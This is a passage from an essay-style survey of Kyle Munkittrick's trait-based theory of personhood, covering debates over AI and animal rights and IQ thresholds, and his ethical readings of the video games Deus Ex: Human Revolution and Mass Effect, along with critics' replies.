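Munkittrick meant his scheme to protect artificial minds too, and he named the robots WALL-E and EVE as examples. But he didn't say how much weight each trait carries, and this matters for present AI systems. They use language and tools, solve problems and reason abstractly, which is half his list, and they do most of it better than any parrot or toddler. Whether they are sentient is an open question. If the traits simply add up, a chatbot might outrank a gorilla. To avoid this, Munkittrick would have to require sentience rather than count it as one trait among eight.

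The computer scientist Joanna Bryson opposes legal personhood for machines, whatever their traits. Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, argues that no artefact can be a human's peer, and that giving responsibility to anything a company can manufacture and quickly copy would create a way for capital to gain power. The second point is a serious one for Munkittrick because software, unlike gorillas, can easily be copied in large numbers to win an election or a lawsuit. He could still support forbidding cruelty to copies while denying them the vote, roughly as the law treats young children.

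Some legal proposals don't base personhood on traits. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, notes that the European Parliament's 2017 resolution raised the possibility of a specific legal status for robots. The Google DeepMind paper *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons and can separate, for instance so that there is somebody to sanction when an AI breaks a contract. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects lawyers to argue for AI personhood by analogy with the rights of corporations. Corporations have no feelings, so this kind of legal personhood would not show that a machine has the moral standing Munkittrick had in mind.

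### Humans with unequal abilities

The reader who asked about unequal humans under IEET's reprint of Munkittrick's essay had seen the difficulty with grading rights by traits. Someone replying in the thread accepted that such people would have different rights and proposed a "threshold theory", in which everyone above a certain level of personhood has one set of rights and those between that level and a lower one have another. People with IQs of 120 and 130 would have the same rights, but people with IQs of 65 and 90 would not. The commenter may well be Munkittrick, since the reply answers a question about the essay and defends its system, but IEET's copy of the thread no longer shows commenters' names and nothing in it confirms this.

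The effect of an IQ cutoff for rights would depend on where it was set. IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a cutoff of 70 would put about 2 per cent of people in the lower group, and a cutoff of 85 about 16 per cent. Scores also vary by a few points between sittings, so people near the cutoff could gain or lose rights by retaking the test.

Another claim in the reply was that people with very different levels of personhood already have different rights. This is partly true, since courts can appoint a guardian for an adult who cannot manage money or consent to surgery. But courts assess which decisions the person can make, and the law protects that person's life as much as anyone else's.

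Smith (2011) warned that if people came to see a toddler as a parrot's moral equal, "the parrot wouldn't gain the right to life, the toddler would lose it". He gave no example of an animal law that had weakened protections for children, so this is only a prediction. Smith made a better argument in his second reply, where he wrote that the value of human life would become relative instead of intrinsic. Abilities come in degrees, so anyone who bases rights on them has to explain why the rights should be equal. Human exceptionalists can explain this easily, because they base rights on being human, and everyone is equally human.

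Munkittrick's best available answer is a single low threshold for personhood. According to Agar (2012), who disputes the view, the philosopher Allen Buchanan holds that persons can enhance their powers but not their moral status, because no status is higher than personhood. On this view, everyone above the threshold has equal moral status, however intelligent they are. Munkittrick could set the threshold at sentience and some self-awareness, give everyone above it the right to life and freedom from torture, and tie only particular permissions, such as voting or driving, to particular abilities. The person with an IQ of 65 would then lose nothing that matters to Smith.

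The same answer applies to the complaint in First Things that animals would have rights without responsibilities. In *Legal personhood for non-human animals*, Roland Danil (2018) points out that people with permanent mental incapacity cannot take part fully in society either, yet the law rightly counts them as persons.

Even a low threshold for personhood may exclude newborn babies and people in permanent comas. According to BioEdge, conservative bioethicists count every human as a person because humans have a basic capacity for conscious activity, even if they never use it, while liberals tend to require actual self-awareness. Munkittrick could include them all by treating being human as sufficient but not necessary for personhood. All humans, including Smith's toddler, would then qualify automatically, and other beings, such as the parrot, would qualify by their traits. But this would give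 some weight to species, so "Persons, not People" would no longer be quite true.

Agar argues that enhancement could create "post-persons", with a higher moral status than persons, and that this would be bad. Sparrow, in *The perils of post persons*, adds that post-persons might have their own threshold for personhood and judge ordinary humans to fall below it, much as adults now treat children.

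Munkittrick thought personhood rights would prevent "Gattaca scenarios", named after the film in which employers sort people by their genes. But the IQ version of his scheme could create one. Testers score IQ against the current population and reset the average to 100. If enhancement became normal and raised the average by 35 of today's points, a person who would score 100 today and declined enhancement would score 65, and so fall into the lower group without having become less able.

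## Ethics in video games: Deus Ex and Mass Effect

Munkittrick came to think that video games were an unusually good medium for ethics because a player may have to make decisions that a filmgoer only watches, such as how to treat a clever ape or a robot. He published three posts about *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* in August and September 2011, and in February 2012 he made the case at much greater length in an essay on *Mass Effect*.

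### Deus Ex: Human Revolution

The game takes place in 2027, when companies sell mechanical body parts that outperform natural ones. The player controls Adam Jensen, head of security at one of these companies, Sarif Industries. Attackers nearly kill Jensen early on, and surgeons save him with extensive augmentations that he never chose.

In *I Would Hope That Saner Minds Would Prevail*, Munkittrick (2011) interviewed the game's lead writer, Mary DeMarle. She had thought of cyborgs as science fiction until her research persuaded her that they were probable within her lifetime. She also explained how augmentation spreads in the game. Better electrodes make the technology practical, while wars and natural disasters leave many people needing artificial limbs. Then a terrorist attack disrupts the oil industry, governments open shale reserves, and most of the dangerous, well-paid jobs there go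 to augmented workers. Able-bodied people who cannot compete sue for the right to have their healthy limbs amputated.

Munkittrick did not follow up on the lawsuits, though they raise a problem for his seven conditions. He had treated the choice to replace a healthy limb as a sign that a transhuman society was arriving. DeMarle's workers would meet that condition, but they would make the choice because they need a job. The legal right to bodily freedom that Munkittrick also wanted would allow them to have the operation but would not reduce the pressure to have it.

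DeMarle took a moderate view of augmentation. She called it a tool and thought individuals should decide for themselves whether to use it, as long as they harm nobody else, but said she would probably keep her natural limbs. She could imagine violence between supporters and opponents because people tend to force their views on others.

Three days later, Munkittrick published an interview with Will Rosellini, the game's scientific consultant. Munkittrick asked what would happen if large corporations made the implants. Rosellini replied that they already did, and that governments had the greatest potential to abuse the technology. His example was MK-ULTRA, a secret American programme of mind-control experiments.

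Munkittrick (2011) published his own reading of the game, *The Human Future Remains Unchosen*, on 1 September. He argued that progress is not guaranteed, that people bring it about by their decisions, and that failing to decide also has consequences. He read the main characters as representing positions in the debate over enhancement. Hugh Darrow invented augmentation, but his own body rejects it and he dreads what he has started. David Sarif, who manufactures it, thinks the benefit to future generations outweighs the harm to people now. William Taggart, who leads the opposition, believes that human limits protect people. The only opinions Jensen expresses about his augmentations are those the player picks for him.

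The game ends at an installation in the Arctic Ocean, where Eliza, an AI that controls the news, offers Jensen four choices:

- Expose the conspiracy behind the story's disasters, which would cripple progress towards enhancement.
- Promote enhancement without reservation and remove the watchdogs.
- Hide the conspiracy, support the watchdogs and slow enhancement to a crawl.
- Destroy the means of control, and Jensen with them.

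Munkittrick called all four endings "horrifying" and thought none was the right answer, so the player has to look for the "least worst option". A player who thinks the public should decide about enhancement has a good reason not to hide the conspiracy, and might well prefer the last ending, after which nobody controls the news. Munkittrick noticed that Eliza can offer the choice only because she controls public opinion, but he did not count this against any of the endings.

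He also praised the plot for leaving the technology neutral and blaming only the Illuminati, the secret society behind the conspiracy. DeMarle later said in GamesRadar's *Whats it like to make Deus Ex?* that she pulled the story slightly too far against transhumanism, partly because of its dystopian setting. She nevertheless considered each ending the "correct" one, according to PC Gamer's *Deus Ex writer*.

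### The Mass Effect games and the essay

BioWare, a Canadian company, released the three original *Mass Effect* games in 2007, 2010 and 2012. The player controls Commander Shepard, a human officer in the twenty-second century, and spends dozens of hours exploring, talking to other characters and fighting. Humans have recently discovered the mass relays, ancient machines that make travel across the galaxy possible, and have met many older species. Three of these species govern through a Council on a giant space station called the Citadel. Shepard learns that the Reapers, a race of enormous intelligent machines, wipe out all advanced civilisations every fifty thousand years and are coming back. Many people refuse to believe this, so Shepard has to find allies among species that often distrust humans and each other.

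Munkittrick's essay, *Why Mass Effect is the Most Important Science Fiction Universe of Our Generation*, first appeared on Pop Bioethics on 17 February 2012, according to a footnote in a later piece for PopMatters (2012). The science fiction site io9 also ran it, and IEET reprinted it on 28 February. Writing in the Portland Mercury, Erik Henriksen (2012) called it "exceedingly well-reasoned" in *Is Mass Effect "The Most Important Science Fiction Universe of Our Generation"?*, though he was not sure that the games had changed science fiction forever. io9's *Why Mass Effect should be the next great space opera on television* repeats a weaker version of the claim, calling the games' universe "one of the most important".

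Munkittrick based the claim on the games' medium, their message and their philosophy.

### Choices with lasting consequences

Munkittrick argued that the video game medium matters partly because artists can render an alien as easily as a human. Television needs human actors, so its important characters are mostly human, whereas Mass Effect can fill the Citadel with crowds of other species. Players can also choose Shepard's sex, appearance and sexuality.

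His main point was about players' decisions. The first two games pass more than 1,000 variables to the third, so Shepard can lose an ally for the rest of the series because of a choice. Players often have to choose with too little information, relying on characters who have selfish motives. Munkittrick also drew on his interview with Daniel Erickson, lead writer of another BioWare game. Erickson told him that good voice acting provokes complex emotions, and that players become invested in a character when they choose what the character feels instead of the exact words the character says.

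Players' accounts support some of this. *What value does humanity bring to galactic civilization?* (BitterOldPunk, 2012), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, linked to the essay and drew 193 comments. One player described causing the death of Wrex, a popular ally, by picking a line of dialogue without knowing where it would lead. The player's boyfriend would not allow a second attempt, and the player came to agree that the choice had been true to Shepard and had to stand. Others argued over the end of the first game, when Shepard can rescue the Council or concentrate on the attacking Reaper. The game treats the rescue as the virtuous choice, but one commenter thought it selfish to risk every life in the galaxy to avoid feeling guilty about a few politicians.

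That is a real ethical argument prompted by a game. But another commenter complained that the game often colour-codes its dialogue options to show which will work, and penalises players who do not stick to one moral style. Players who are trying to earn morality points have less reason to think about what is right.

The games also don't let players decide their most important moral question, which is whether to work with other species. Players can insult aliens, but they have to recruit them. In *Don't Fear the Reapers, Fear Multiculturalism*, Callahan cites Munkittrick's essay as a good summary of fans' passion for the series and shares some of that enthusiasm. But he points out that a player who refused to work with other species at all could not play the game.

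Callahan's best example of ethical play comes from the second game. The geth are intelligent machines that rebelled against their makers, the quarians. One faction, which the other geth call heretics, has joined the Reapers, and Shepard's team sets out to destroy its base. Legion, a geth on the team, reports that a virus could rewrite the heretics to agree with the other geth. Shepard's companions disagree about whether this would be right, and the player can hear their arguments at length before deciding. Anyone who thinks it wrong to brainwash human enemies has to explain why doing it to machines would be acceptable, or why killing them would be better. This supports Munkittrick's case for games better than the thousand variables do, because the player has to compare reasons as well as live with a result.

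### Humans as a minor species

Munkittrick summed up the message of *Mass Effect* as "human beings are delusional about their importance". Humans have no seat on the Council when the story begins, and species that have waited far longer for one resent them. He thought that players, whatever their own race or sex, meet prejudice against Shepard for being human and so learn to see other low-status species as fellow sufferers.

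Several people in BitterOldPunk's thread replied that humans turn out to be special after all, since they are rising fast, the Reapers take a particular interest in them in the second game, and a human keeps saving everybody. Rory Marinich, who was writing an undergraduate thesis on games, raised a deeper objection, that a game that depends on the importance of the player's actions is a poor way to teach players that they are insignificant. This is a strong objection to the message as Munkittrick stated it, but it weakens his point about prejudice less, because an important person can still face contempt for belonging to the wrong group. However, another commenter noted that players can respond to that prejudice by making Shepard a bigot, and that some of Shepard's companions will come to share the bigotry.

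The message was not new, either. A commenter pointed to David Brin's *Uplift* novels, in which humans are also despised newcomers in an ancient galactic society. Callahan adds that the aliens are stock human types, such as the clever salarians, warlike krogan and money-minded volus.

### The contrast with Star Trek

Munkittrick argued that lowering the status of humans makes players more open to other kinds of mind and body, and he contrasted *Mass Effect* with *Star Trek*. In *Star Trek*, he wrote, engineered people are supremacists, and cyborgs and androids either threaten humanity, like the Borg, or desperately want to be human, like Data. In *Mass Effect*, Miranda, a genetically engineered woman, is superior in some ways but also self-aware and reflective. Legion and EDI, the AI aboard Shepard's ship, want to help and understand humans without becoming or destroying them. Legion objects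 to the term "artificial life" and prefers "synthetic" because it does not regard itself as an imitation.

This is unfair to *Star Trek*, including the three series Munkittrick named. In "The Measure of a Man", a 1989 episode of *The Next Generation*, a scientist wants to take Data apart, and a judge rules that Data is not property and may refuse. In "I, Borg" (1992), the crew plan to use a captured Borg as a weapon against the rest of the Borg, but abandon the plan after getting to know him. Julian Bashir, the doctor in *Deep Space Nine*, had illegal genetic enhancement as a child. His father goes to prison for it, so Munkittrick was right that the society in *Star Trek* fears enhancement, but Bashir is one of the heroes, and the writers clearly meant viewers to sympathise with him.

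Munkittrick also compared the villains of one series with the heroes of the other. *Mass Effect* has its own version of *Star Trek*'s Borg in the Collectors, whom the Reapers have turned into mindless slaves. He described them with horror later in the essay. EDI is also not so different from Data. According to Kotaku Australia, she may be in love with the ship's human pilot.

Even a fair contrast would not show that beings like EDI have moral status. Players like her because writers gave her good lines and an actor delivered them well, which is how Erickson said BioWare produces emotion. The same skill could make players care about a machine with no inner life. Sympathy can get a player to consider a being whose claims they would otherwise have dismissed, but whether that being is a person would still depend on the mental traits Munkittrick based personhood on.

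### Cosmicism and the value of survival

Munkittrick based his account of the games' philosophy on cosmicism, the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft's idea that the universe is indifferent to humanity. In this view, no god watches over the universe, and humans are too small and short-lived to matter in it. Munkittrick preferred a bleaker version, in which the universe has a meaning too far beyond human understanding for people ever to share in it. He was inconsistent about this, since he also praised *Mass Effect* for confronting "a godless, meaningless universe".

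He got from cosmicism to the question of survival roughly as follows:

1. Most science fiction assumes that intelligent life has a purpose and that humans add something to the universe.
2. In the first game, a Reaper called Sovereign tells Shepard that organic life is an accident. The Reapers built the mass relays so that civilisations would develop along the paths they wanted, and they decide when each one ends.
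3. Players can therefore no longer assume that life has a purpose, and have to ask why anyone should fight to survive.
4. To answer, they must ask what galactic civilisation contributes to the universe, what humanity contributes to that civilisation, and what they themselves contribute to humanity.

Munkittrick thought that without an answer to these questions, there was no real reason to stop machines from replacing organic life as the bearers of intelligence. He did not claim that the games provide an answer.

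The third step is weak. Even if the universe has no purpose for the krogan, a species that other species made nearly infertile, they still have reason to want living children. People can value their lives and friends even if these have no cosmic value. The fourth step conflicts with Munkittrick's theory of personhood, under which a gorilla has rights because of its mental traits, whether or not it contributes to civilisation.

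A commenter in BitterOldPunk's thread observed that the Reapers are an odd choice to represent indifference, because they have understandable aims and pay close attention to their victims. The commenter preferred the alien ocean in Stanisław Lem's *Solaris*, which nobody can understand.

Munkittrick also drew the transhumanist conclusion that if the Reapers designed the course of civilisation, then "natural" development was always artificial, and altering bodies is no longer obviously evil. But players could as easily draw the opposite lesson, since the beings who interfered with nature are the villains.

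The technology writer Kevin Kelly was more receptive. On his blog, The Technium, he took an interest in the suggestion that later scholars might study the games for their underlying assumptions rather than their explicit content. He set aside the question of whether *Mass Effect* was the greatest science fiction story.

### The ending

Munkittrick published the essay before the third game came out in March 2012. One MetaFilter commenter called it premature to praise a story that was only two-thirds complete, and the ending proved the commenter right. In the game's last minutes, the intelligence that controls the Reapers asks Shepard to choose between controlling them, destroying them, and merging organic with synthetic life.

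The scene damages each part of Munkittrick's case. Players who had expected their earlier decisions to shape the outcome found that everyone faced much the same final choice. The Reapers turn out to be neither indifferent nor beyond human comprehension, because they have a purpose, which Callahan describes as protecting less advanced species from stronger ones. Kotaku Australia objects that the finale treats war between organic life and AI as inevitable, although EDI and the geth had shown otherwise, and that Shepard cannot mention the geth in reply.

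Many fans were furious about the ending. The PopMatters critic who had cited Munkittrick's essay in support of the games' importance found the ending unsatisfying but defended it on the grounds that Shepard has to trust the survivors to manage a new world that neither Shepard nor the player will see. This defence fits Munkittrick's interest in choosing without knowing the result, but no source records his own opinion of the ending.
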